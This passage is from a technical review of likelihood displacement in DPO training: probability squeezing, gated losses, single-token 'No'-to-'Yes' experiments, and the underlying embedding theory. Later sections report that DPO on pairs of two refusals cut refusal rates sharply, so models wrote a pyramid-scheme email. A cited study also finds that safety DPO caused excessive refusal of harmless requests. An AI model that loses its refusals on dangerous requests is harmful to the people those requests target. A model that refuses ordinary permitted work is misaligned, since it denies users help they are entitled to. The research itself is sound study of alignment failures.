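| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training on worse answers made the model slightly worse, as one would expect, and it pulled ahead only after DPO. That reversal is the persuasive part of the result. The modified SFT stage also used twice as many responses, but if the extra text explained the whole advantage, that advantage should have appeared before DPO.

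The remedy does not work on every model. When Mouiche and Bahi tried it on Pythia-410M with the same dataset, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 12.2 nats, compared with 11.9 with ordinary SFT. Unrelated responses fell by 20.3 nats instead of 27.6, so the squeeze may have eased without any benefit to the chosen response.

Their own diagnosis is that pushing a rejected response down does no harm until its probability becomes very low, in what they call a valley. They therefore multiply the rejected log-ratio in the DPO loss by a gate,

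$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The rejected term keeps 99% of its weight when $s$ is 0.2, half when $s$ is 0.1 and less than 1% when $s$ is near zero.

| Method (Pythia-410M) | Increase in margin | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO with gate | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
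| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |

All figures are in nats. The comparison with plain DPO proves little by itself, since the gated model also separated the pairs less. The comparison with IPO is more informative because IPO reached the same margin as the gated model, but lowered the log-probabilities of unrelated responses more than five times as much. However, Cal-DPO, which steers implicit rewards towards fixed targets, achieved most of the gated model's benefit without checking for valleys.

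The gate may also help for a reason unrelated to valleys. With a gate of 0.5, if the log-probabilities of both responses fall by 10 nats, the gated margin falls by 5 nats and the loss rises. With any weight below one on the rejected term, an equal fall in both raises the loss, so the gate partly removes the flat direction that permits displacement.

Mouiche and Bahi also found that the problem varies widely between models. On Anthropic's data, DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses by 6.2 nats in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. They conclude that model size alone does not determine how severe the problem is. But the rejected responses in LLaMA-7B fell by less than 1 nat, so training had barely changed the model, and more training might have revealed the same pattern. With the gate, the chosen responses became more likely in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

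In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a very similar weight for models that take images as well as text. It shrinks the rejected term when the response's average token log-probability is low. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B on 10,000 simple image-captioning examples and compared its output distributions on 1,000 others before and after training. Plain DPO moved about 45% of the probability mass, and in the examples they plotted, the top token's probability often ended above 80%. With the weight, about 15% of the mass moved, and the top token's probability stayed at 50–60%. Plain DPO also made the model overconfident, raising its calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) from 0.12 to 0.25.

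Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the same token led before training. If a token finished at 80% at a position where 45% of the mass moved, it must have started with at least 35%, so it was already a strong candidate, though perhaps not the leading one. A smaller push also moves less mass of any kind, and the comparison does not correct for that. In a separate test, replacing the adaptive weight with a constant lowered the captions' CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, only from 142.6 to 141.5. Omitting the special SFT stage before DPO lowered it by five points. The adaptive weight seems to matter less for caption quality than the paper suggests.

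### Why concentration might help

Tianjian Li has argued that this kind of concentration may partly explain why DPO works well. This is plausible because a model's most probable output is often better than a random sample from it. Developers use this when they sample at a lower temperature, which sharpens the next-token distribution. At a temperature of 0.7, the four-token distribution above becomes (0.72, 0.21, 0.06, 0.02), almost the same as after the push against D. On this view, some of DPO's gain comes from making the model more consistent, and the preferences contribute less than they appear to.

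Ren and Sutherland's comparisons partly support this. After four passes of standard DPO, with concentration well under way, the judges preferred the model to its SFT starting point 67% and 64% of the time. But the version with less concentration beat it, so concentration cannot account for all of the improvement, and some of the concentration did harm. Both versions occasionally produced degenerate text, the standard one more often. A direct test would compare the DPO model with the SFT model sampled at a lower temperature, which sharpens the output without using any preferences.

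The argument also depends on the favoured response being good. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Jian and colleagues found that DPO lowered accuracy from 44.3% after SFT to 35.4% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and from 50.5% to 49.6% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. They did not measure concentration in these runs, so the cause is uncertain. But a small model's most likely answer to a hard problem is often wrong, and sharpening the distribution would make the model give that answer more often.

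## One-word answers: from "No" to "Yes"

Razin and colleagues found that the chosen token can lose nearly all its probability even when every answer is a single token, and that for a while much of the mass can sit on a word with the opposite meaning. The squeezing effect should disappear in this setting because the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same context, so the upward push on one and the downward push on the other cancel for every other token.

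### The Persona experiments

The experiment used 1,000 prompts from Persona, a collection of statements for testing a model's traits. Each prompt gives a statement and asks whether the model would say it. Some of the statements endorse the idea that the ends justify the means. A short SFT stage first taught the models to answer in one token. The labels were chosen at random from "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" for statements that endorse the idea, and from "Yes", "Yeah", "Sure", "Certainly" and "Absolutely" for the rest. This imitates safety training, so answering "Yes" to a statement that endorses the idea counts as a failure.

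Razin and colleagues then ran DPO for 100 steps on one prompt and one pair of tokens, with $\beta = 0.1$. They did ten runs per model and pair, with a randomly chosen prompt for each run, and dropped any run in which the loss ever rose. At least five runs remained for each model and pair. In the table, ␣ marks a leading space, which makes "␣yes" a different token from "yes". Gains are in percentage points.

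| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Its net gain by step 100 | Other main gains by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | 18 | ␣Yes 60, ␣yes 13 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | – | ␣No 44, ␣no 40 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | 71 | ␣Yes 19, ␣yes 3 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | 84 | no 1.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | – | ␣yes 69, yes 26 |
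| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | 86 | sure 1 |

A dash means that the chosen token was among the three biggest gainers in at most one run.

The falls look large partly because they are measured from a peak to a later low, not from the start of training to the end. In the first row, the probability of "Yes" rose from about 9% to 96% within a few steps, then dropped to 27%, still three times its starting value. In four of the six rows, the chosen token finished well above where it began, so those runs on average show no likelihood displacement under the start-to-end definition.

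Probability mass shifts to the opposite word only briefly. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" had gained 40 points by step 5, averaged over all eight runs. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the top gainers, and "␣no" and "␣No" had gained a combined 99 points. Llama-3-8B showed a similar pattern when trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes". At step 5, "Perhaps", "Maybe", "Never" and "No" each ranked among the top gainers in one of the five runs, with gains of 11 to 34 points, but none of them did by step 25.

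Without the SFT stage, the results varied between models. The probability of OLMo-1B's chosen tokens fell much less, from 89% to 74% for "Yes" and from 98% to 85% for "No". In Llama-3-8B, "Sure" fell from 99% to almost zero as "␣certain" gained 93 points, but "Sure" had recovered completely by step 100. In Gemma-2B, trained to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" again rose first, gaining 40 points at step 5 in seven of ten runs. By step 25, "No" had gained 94 points in all ten.

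IPO needed a learning rate ten times lower to train stably, so the sequence of changes took more steps. For OLMo-1B, "Yes" gained 50 points by step 25 in all ten runs, and "␣no" had gained 94 by step 100. For Gemma-2B, "Yeah" gained 45 points by step 25 in six of ten runs, although the largest fall of "No" averaged only 3 points. An opposite word can evidently gain a lot of probability even when the chosen word loses little.

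Across all 18 combinations of model, pair and training method, the tokens that had gained noticeable probability by step 100 meant roughly the same as the chosen one. The displacement was catastrophic partway through training but benign by the end. This is only partly reassuring, because an ordinary DPO run passes over each pair once or a few times, so five steps on one prompt may be closer to real training than a hundred are.

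Dropping the runs with a rising loss only partly guards against unstable training. The loss depends only on the margin, so a run can overshoot in other directions while its loss falls smoothly. But DPO gave similar results at half the learning rate and at five times the rate, so overshooting is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### Hidden embeddings and token unembeddings

Razin and colleagues start their explanation at the model's last layer. They call the final hidden state after the prompt the "hidden embedding", $h$, and token $z$'s row of the output matrix its "token unembedding", $u_z$. The logit of $z$ is the dot product $u_z \cdot h$.

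In the log-ratio of the chosen token to the rejected one, the softmax denominators cancel:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = v\cdot h, \qquad v = u_{y_w} - u_{y_l}$$

The margin therefore widens fastest when $h$ moves along $v$. This movement changes the logit of every token $z$, including tokens outside the pair, in proportion to $u_z \cdot v$.

Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues expresses this for gradient descent with very small steps. They treat $h$ as a free parameter, a simplification known as the unconstrained features model. For any token $z$ outside the pair,

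$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\log\pi_\theta(z \mid x) = u_z\cdot v + c$$

Here $\tau$ is training time, rescaled to account for the changing strength of the loss gradient, and $c$ is the same for every such token. If the unembeddings do not change, $c$ is minus the probability-weighted average of $u_{z'} \cdot v$ over all tokens. A token gains probability only if its dot product with $v$ exceeds that average, so a positive dot product is not enough.

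Theorem 1 covers the chosen token, whose logit changes in proportion to $u_{y_w}\cdot v = \|u_{y_w}\|^2 - u_{y_w}\cdot u_{y_l}$. This is small or negative if the two unembeddings point in similar directions. The token's probability also rises less, or falls, if probable tokens outside the pair align well with $v$, because they raise the average logit change, which the chosen token's own change must exceed for its probability to rise.

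### Three words in two dimensions

Real unembeddings have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to send "No" to "Yes". Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with these unembeddings:

- No: $(-1, 1)$
- Never: $(-2, 1)$
- Yes: $(1.5, 0)$

If "No" is the preferred answer and "Never" is the rejected one, then $v = (-1,1) - (-2,1) = (1,0)$. The alignments with $v$ are −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and 1.5 for "Yes". Moving $h$ along $v$ therefore lowers the logits of "No" and "Never" and raises the logit of "Yes". The margin between "No" and "Never" still grows, because the logit of "Never" falls twice as fast.

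Let the hidden embedding start at $(1, 5)$ and keep the unembeddings fixed. "No" is then the most probable word by a wide margin.

| Increase in margin (nats) | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 15% | 19% |
| 1 | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.4% | 92% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss has only fallen from 0.69 to 0.60 by the last row. "No" also gains slightly at the very beginning, while "Never" still has a lot of probability to lose.

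Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes most of what the two words share, including their negative meaning. The remaining difference may be that "No" is a plain answer to a yes-or-no question, as "Yes" is.

The same three vectors give a benign result when "No" is chosen over "Yes". Here $v$ is $(-2.5, 1)$, and the alignments are 3.5 for "No", 6 for "Never" and −3.75 for "Yes". "Never" gains on "No", so the model's answer keeps its meaning. The Persona runs mostly fit this pattern. When the two words in a pair were opposites, probability moved to other spellings of the chosen word. It moved to words with the opposite meaning mainly when the two words in the pair meant nearly the same thing.

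To get evidence from real models, Razin and colleagues split $v$ into a part along the chosen token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for all six pairs, so tokens unrelated to the chosen one could align with $v$. But the six include pairs that produced only benign gains. For "Yes" over "No" in Gemma-2B, the parallel part had length 0.94 and the perpendicular part 2.57, yet no opposite word gained probability. For "Sure" over "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, the lengths were nearly equal, at 0.67 and 0.71, and several opposite words gained. A sharper test, which Razin and colleagues do not report, would rank the whole vocabulary by $u_z\cdot v$ and compare that ranking with the tokens that gained.

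### When the unembeddings train as well

The example holds the unembeddings fixed, but training changes them too. Each step adds a multiple of $h$ to the chosen token's unembedding, subtracts the same multiple from the rejected token's, and leaves the others alone. For the chosen token, this adds

$$\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\,\|h\|^2$$

to the rate at which its log-probability changes. The term is never negative. If $h$ is fixed and only the unembeddings train, it is the only term, so the chosen token cannot lose probability at all (Proposition 3 of the same paper). Any fall in the one-token setting has to come from the movement of the hidden embedding.

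When both parts train, a token $z$ outside the pair gains on the chosen one only if $(u_z - u_{y_w})\cdot v > \|h\|^2$. In the example, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 26, so "Yes" would immediately lose ground to the chosen token. The two-dimensional explanation then seems to fail, but the outcome depends on scale. Multiplying every unembedding by some factor and dividing $h$ by the same factor changes the outcome while leaving all the probabilities unchanged.

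| Factor | Left side at the start | Right side at the start | What happens to "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 26 | Falls from the start |
| 2 | 10 | 6.5 | Rises from 6% to 12%, then falls |
| 3 | 22.5 | 2.9 | Rises above 99.9%; "No" retakes the lead at a margin of about 85 nats |

Where the displaced mass goes therefore depends on the lengths of vectors inside the model, and the output probabilities alone don't determine it. In a real network, $h$ also depends on many shared weights, so it may move much faster or slower relative to the unembeddings than this calculation assumes.

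"Yes" eventually loses in every row, and this holds in general. Let $L$ be the log-ratio of a token outside the pair to the chosen one, and $M$ that of the chosen token to the rejected one. Differentiating twice with respect to $\tau$ gives

$$L'' = 2L - 3M, \qquad M'' = 8M$$

$M$ eventually grows like $e^{2.83\tau}$. Without the $-3M$ term, $L$ could grow only like $e^{1.41\tau}$, so that term eventually dominates and the chosen token overtakes every token outside the pair. This could be why "No" and "Sure" recovered in several of the Persona runs. With plain gradient descent, though, the recovery in the last row would practically never happen, because at a margin of 85 nats and $\beta = 0.1$, the push is about 0.04% of its initial strength.

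The Persona runs used RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. This rescaling largely offsets the weakening push and also changes how fast the hidden embedding moves relative to the unembeddings. The theory identifies forces that could produce the observed swings, but it can't predict when the swings will occur.

### Why the favourite can lose

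The squeezing effect predicts that the most probable output other than the rejected one gains probability. But in the Persona runs, the chosen token was often that output when its probability began to fall. In Llama-3-8B, "Yes" peaked at an average probability of 99%, then lost nearly all of it, mostly to "␣yes".

The two analyses make different assumptions. The squeezing calculation holds the hidden embedding fixed and includes only the downward push on the rejected token. Mouiche and Bahi reproduced the effect in a linear classifier, but their test cases also apply one push at a time. DPO on a one-word answer pushes the chosen token up and the rejected token down in the same context, and by Proposition 3 the chosen token's probability cannot fall unless the hidden embedding moves.

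Once the hidden embedding moves, a token's gain depends on its alignment with $v$. A token that starts with a probability of one in a million can still become the most probable if its alignment is high enough, though it takes longer. Current probability has more effect on when a token gains than on whether it does. This would account for the order of events in OLMo-1B if "Yes" was fairly probable before training and only moderately aligned with $v$, while "␣no" was rare and better aligned. Razin and colleagues do not give the starting probabilities, so this explanation is a guess. "Yes" may also have been the most probable token before DPO began.

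*Stable Preference Optimization* reaches the opposite conclusion about the most probable output, but its proof requires the gradients of other outputs to differ from those of the chosen and rejected outputs. "␣yes" very probably violates that condition when "Yes" is the chosen token.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as a single phenomenon and uses the terms interchangeably. It attributes the phenomenon to the push against rejected answers, which it finds makes errors grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply. Proposition 3 is a good reason to keep the terms separate, because it describes a setting where the push against the rejected token causes squeezing but the chosen token's probability never falls. The proposition doesn't rule out that squeezing matters in longer answers,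 where the two pushes only partly cancel.

### Longer answers and larger datasets

For longer responses, the log-ratio is exactly linear in the hidden embedding only at the position where the two responses first diverge, as *MetaSteer* (2026) notes in its comparison of DPO with methods that steer a model by editing its internal vectors. If "Yes, it is." is chosen over "Yes, I think so.", that is the position after "Yes,", and $v$ is the unembedding of "it" minus that of "I". A dataset with many different pairs has many different directions $v$. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless argues that DPO acts much like adding a steering vector to a model's activations. If so, the common direction must come from regularities in the data or the network, because the linear identity does not supply one.

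Theorem 7 of Razin and colleagues gives the rate of change for any response $z$ whose first token differs from those of both responses in the pair, which also differ from each other:

$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\log\pi_\theta(z \mid x) = c + u_{z_1}\cdot v_1 + \sum_{k,k'}\beta^{+}_{kk'}\; h^{z}_{k}\cdot h^{w}_{k'} - \sum_{k,k'}\beta^{-}_{kk'}\; h^{z}_{k}\cdot h^{l}_{k'}$$

The second term is the single-token term applied to the first tokens of the responses, where $v_1$ is the difference between the unembeddings of the first chosen and first rejected tokens. The vector $h^z_k$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of $z$, and $w$ and $l$ mark the chosen and rejected responses. The sums compare every position in $z$ with every position in the chosen and rejected responses.

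The coefficients $\beta^{\pm}_{kk'}$ lie between −2 and 2. Each is the dot product of two prediction errors, where an error is the one-hot vector of the actual next token minus the model's predicted distribution. The coefficient is positive if two positions have the same next token and the model gave it low probability at both. When the coefficient is positive, a position in $z$ that resembles one in the chosen response pushes the probability of $z$ up, and a position that resembles one in the rejected response pushes it down. When the coefficient is negative, both effects reverse.

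The theorem does not show that responses similar to the chosen one gain probability. With three responses of 100 tokens each, the two sums contain 20,000 products, and nobody knows the typical signs of their coefficients for an arbitrary $z$. For the chosen response, Razin and colleagues measured the corresponding coefficients and found that over 69% were positive on average. They based the similarity score they use to filter safety data on this regularity. For other responses, they say it is hard to describe which kinds gain or whether the displacement will be benign, and they leave the question to future work.

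The theorem is a little more definite about shared openings. Extra terms generally raise the probability of $z$ if it begins with the same tokens as the chosen response, and lower it if it begins like the rejected one. This fits the experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a close variant of the chosen response gained probability after a single step. They made the variant by hand, swapping synonyms, rephrasing and changing punctuation, so it probably shared long stretches of text with the original. A paraphrase with a different opening would better test whether similar meaning alone is enough to raise the probability.

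The theorem also leaves out most of the parameter sharing in a real transformer, because the unconstrained features model gives every context its own free hidden embedding. Two responses with different openings can then affect each other only through the unembeddings and the shared first position.

Adding prompts can make the fall worse even when the answers are single tokens. Theorem 8 in the same paper assumes that no prompt appears twice, and it gives two ways for a preference pair on one prompt to lower the probability of the chosen token on another. Both require the two prompts' hidden embeddings to have a positive dot product, as was the case for any two Persona prompts. The first is a contradiction, where "No" is chosen for one prompt and rejected for the other. The second can happen without a contradiction. Suppose "No" is the chosen answer to the first prompt, where the model also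 gives "Yes" a probability of 5% and "Sure" 1%. A pair on the second prompt with "Yes" chosen over "Sure" then pushes "No" down and "Yes" up on the first prompt. The coefficient in this example is only −0.04, compared with about −1 for a contradiction, but a large dataset contains many such pairs.

### Later tests

No one seems to have published a repeat of the Persona test on newer models. The closest follow-ups study GRPO, which trains a model on its own sampled answers, raising the probability of correct ones and lowering that of incorrect ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that correct answers often gain little probability or lose some, and calls this lazy likelihood displacement. The term covers any gain below a small threshold, so it includes cases where the correct answer's probability didn't fall. Ren's thesis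 includes this work and reports results on Qwen2.5 models, which are somewhat newer than the three in the Persona test.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that call tools in the middle of an answer. According to its theorem, two conditions hold down the probability of correct responses. One is similarity between the hidden embeddings of correct and incorrect responses, as in Razin and colleagues. The other is a low probability for the incorrect responses, which also makes squeezing severe. The two explanations may well apply together in long answers. But both GRPO papers define the problem by the change in the correct response's probability, so they don't establish which other responses gain probability.

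## Safety data: when the answers that gain are worse than the rejected ones

When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", both safe answers to the prompt, the word that briefly gained the most probability was "Yes", which was unsafe and so worse than the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues found that this can also happen with whole responses. They used DPO to train two models to refuse dangerous requests, and afterwards both models refused less often.

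### Pairs made of two refusals

Razin and colleagues used 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to decline, with 85% for training and the rest for testing. They chose Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of these requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal always won against a non-refusal. If both responses had the same label, a general-purpose reward model called PairRM picked the winner. They then trained each model on its own pairs for one pass of DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$.

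| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Chosen log-probability (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on the test prompts were similar. IPO also lowered the refusal rates.

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the preference pair were refusals. One prompt asked for an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme, and Llama declined twice in slightly different words. After DPO, it wrote the email. Complying with such a prompt is worse than either response in the pair, because even the rejected one was safe.

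Razin and colleagues trained the models aggressively. They tried five learning rates and kept the largest one at which the loss finished below its starting value. That rate, $5\times10^{-6}$, is 50 times the one they used on UltraFeedback. One pass over the roughly 370 training pairs, in batches of 32, takes only about a dozen updates, so a few large steps were enough to undo much of the models' safety training. Gentler training might do less damage.

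### Why the loss gives no warning

The earlier example with three answers fits this case closely if $y_1$ and $y_2$ are refusals and $y_3$ is a compliant answer. The reference policy (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) then refuses 80% of the time, about as often as Gemma did. Policy A refuses 88% of the time and policy B only 5.5%, but both have a loss of 0.585 and rank the chosen refusal above the rejected one. Testing on held-out pairs from the same process would not help tell the two policies apart, because most of those pairs would also compare two refusals.

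In a mixed pair, the refusal is preferred and the compliant answer is rejected, so the loss falls when the compliant answer becomes less probable relative to the refusal. When both answers are refusals, the loss has no term for compliance, and which one is labeled preferred has little to do with safety. Razin and colleagues got similar results when they broke ties at random.

The chosen log-probability is a poor alarm too. Both responses in these pairs are samples from the reference policy, so by the identity in *From r to Q* their average log-ratio tends to fall with any large move away from the reference, whether the mass goes to other refusals or to compliance. (The identity is exact only for fresh samples, and these were training examples.)

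### What the controls show about the destination

Razin and colleagues repeated the training with three separate changes. The first added a supervised term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. The second replaced the pairs with "gold" ones, each containing a refusal and a compliant answer. Other models wrote these responses, and people labelled them. The third kept only the 5% of original pairs with the lowest similarity score.

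| Training | Chosen, Gemma (nats) | Chosen, Llama (nats) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Falls sharply |
| With supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Does not fall |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Does not fall |
| Least similar 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rises more than with the supervised term |

In the last row, the chosen refusals lost a great deal of log-probability, yet the models refused more often, so other refusals must have gained. This displacement was benign, but the chosen log-probability fell about as much as in the harmful runs, so it could not be used alone to tell the two cases apart.

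The similarity score used for filtering is

$$\bar h_w\cdot \bar h_l - \|\bar h_w\|^2$$

where $\bar h_w$ and $\bar h_l$ are the averages of the hidden embeddings along the chosen and rejected responses. It has the same form as the first-order condition for displacement, $g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_w\|^2 > 0$, with embeddings in place of gradients. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to score lower than pairs of the same type. Filtering therefore favoured pairs in which compliance was the rejected answer.

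The selection also reduced the amount of training. Five per cent of the data is about 18 pairs, which fit in a single batch, so one pass over them would be one update instead of a dozen. Fewer updates could explain why the refusal rate didn't fall, but not why it rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Training on a random subset of the same size would help separate the effect of the selection from that of shorter training.

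The run with the supervised term used the original pairs and learning rate, so its result shows that fine-tuning on this text does not have to reduce refusals. The runs with gold pairs are a less clean comparison because, besides always putting compliance on the rejected side, they used a fifth of the original learning rate and responses that the models had not written.

Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of two refusals and on pairs of two compliant answers. In both cases, the chosen responses lost probability and refusals fell about as much as with the full data. The run on refusals is the clearest case of probability moving to answers worse than the rejected ones, because compliant answers gained probability even though none appeared in the training pairs.

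The run that paired two compliant answers is harder to explain by analogy with "No" and "Never". If displacement moves probability to answers with the opposite meaning, making two compliant answers less likely should produce more refusals. Perhaps the probability went to other compliant wordings, or the updates weakened refusals on other prompts. Razin and colleagues cite earlier findings that supervised training on seemingly harmless text can undo a model's safety training. Refusal may be easy to lose, in which case opposite meaning is only part of the explanation.

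### SafeRLHF, where DPO raised safety

Xu and colleagues got a different result with Llama-2-7B, which they first trained on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. Their preference data, SafeRLHF, labels helpfulness and safety separately. They chose the more helpful response if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. The steps in the table appear to be cumulative. The helpfulness scores come from a reward model and are relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset.

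| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Extra supervised training on safe responses before DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |

DPO raised the safety rate even with all the pairs included, so this model, unlike the earlier one, did not lose its safety training. The gains from removing same-label pairs fit the finding that such pairs are harmful, but Xu and colleagues offer two other explanations. One is distribution shift, since the Alpaca model had not been trained on text like the preference data. Extra supervised training on safe responses from that data raised the safety rate by 16.4 points. The other is noise or controversy in the same-label pairs.

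There is also a more direct explanation. When both responses in a pair are unsafe, raising the probability of the chosen one would do harm even without displacement. When both are safe, the label rewards helpfulness, and removing those pairs lowered the helpfulness score by more than five points. Training on them may have made the model more helpful but somewhat less safe. Safety rates alone are not enough to distinguish these effects from displacement.

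Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the SORRY-Bench setting. Xu and colleagues had the model generate its own responses, labelled them with a learned reward model, ran DPO and repeated the process. The safety rate was 86.7% after the first round and 99.7% after the second. At a rate of 86.7%, both responses in a pair are safe at least 73% of the time. Unless the researchers removed such pairs, the second round probably had about as many of them as the SORRY-Bench data, yet safety improved. This may be because the reward model favoured the more cautious of two safe answers, which there is no particular reason to expect PairRM to have done.

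### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The SORRY-Bench and SafeRLHF results date from 2024 and come from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still illustrated the danger with Gemma-2B-IT, which, after DPO, outlined how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. Direct replications of the experiment on newer models are hard to find. Razin and colleagues do not claim that the failure is universal.

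The kind of data that caused this problem is common, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the pairs in two popular datasets and kept only those with a safe response chosen over an unsafe one, which left 16% of PKU-SafeRLHF and 8% of HH-RLHF. The reported counts imply that about 82% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs contained two unsafe responses, and about 85% of the HH-RLHF pairs contained two safe ones. Safety training on HH-RLHF therefore mostly compares safe answers with each other, as in the SORRY-Bench data, although the HH-RLHF answers came from another model.

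Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, obtained results that seem to contradict the SORRY-Bench experiment, where self-generated pairs harmed safety and other models' responses did not. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs from several sources, then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. Models were safest when both responses in a pair were their own, chosen by a reward model as the best and worst of several. They were least safe when the rejected responses were their own and the chosen ones came either from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, or from the original dataset, where people had marked them as the better answers.

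The way each group built its pairs may explain much of this. Taking the best and worst of several responses gives a wider contrast than taking two at random. When GPT-4o writes all the chosen responses, its style alone is enough to identify them. In those runs, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, but harmful requests kept succeeding. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned superficial differences, and a simple linear classifier could easily tell the chosen and rejected responses apart. In the gold pairs, both responses came from a varied set of models, so style was a much weaker clue. If this is right, the two responses must differ specifically in whether they comply.

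Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found displacement alongside a rise in refusals rather than a fall. They applied DPO to eight models of roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, using preference pairs built from the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. The models became much more resistant to harmful requests, but they also refused more harmless ones and their answers got worse. In Gemma-2, the model for which the paper plots likelihoods, the chosen responses became markedly less probable. Some of the lost probability may have gone to refusals, which would be safe responses to dangerous requests but worse than ordinary answers to harmless ones. The paper did not track where the probability went, so it shows only a correlation between displacement and excessive refusal.

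Their results also show that a safety score can mislead. With $\beta = 0.01$, the quality of Llama-3.1's output collapsed under DPO. The attack success rate was then a poor measure of safety, since a model that cannot write a coherent answer cannot give useful help with a crime.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a supervised term largely prevented the probability of chosen responses from falling, as it had on SORRY-Bench. The paper did not test whether the probability would have fallen without the term.

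In models that take images as well as text, the corresponding worry is hallucination. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied DPO to InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using about 320,000 pairs. Both chosen and rejected responses lost probability. They argue that the mass moved from words grounded in the image to words that are merely common in such sentences. A model might then mention a fork beside a plate because forks usually appear there, even if the image shows none.

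Huang and colleagues' argument is plausible because correct words often appear in both responses, so the push against the rejected one can lower their probability too. But they infer where the probability went from falling rewards, benchmark scores and attention patterns, which don't directly measure which descriptions became more likely. Many of their rejected captions also came from a model that had limited or no access to the image. A description based on guesswork would resemble those captions, so training should make it less likely. One could test the argument by scoring the same invented details before and after DPO, with and without the image.

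## How the movement is measured in full-size models

A full-size language model can produce far more responses than anyone could score, so researchers can't track all of the probability mass as they did in small artificial settings. Instead, they compute the probability of existing texts before and after training, or sample new texts and sort them into categories. The computed probabilities are exact, but the texts usually hold a negligible share of the mass. Sampling shows where most of the mass is but misses rare responses.

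### The combined probability of the training pair

*Rethinking DPO* tracks $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$, the log of the pair's combined probability, while Qwen2.5-0.5B trains for 100 passes over about 640 UltraFeedback pairs. The value fell under ordinary DPO and held steady under Bounded-DPO, the loss the paper proposes. The paper infers that DPO moved probability mass to out-of-distribution responses, including irrelevant ones.

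This measurement works well for very short answers. In the example with three answers, the pair's total probability is 88% under policy A and 5.5% under policy B, so it distinguishes the two policies, which the DPO loss can't do. Any probability the pair loses must go to $y_3$.

Summing the two responses' probabilities doesn't work when the responses are long. If the two log-probabilities are −150 and −160, the log of the sum is −149.99995, so the combined curve is nearly identical to that of the more probable response. Even reducing both probabilities to zero would free almost no mass. The inference therefore depends on a further assumption, that similar responses also lost probability. The paper calls this likely but does not measure it. Even if the assumption is right, the mass could have gone to good answers in a different style.

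Nor does the steady value under Bounded-DPO show that unseen responses stayed put. That loss replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

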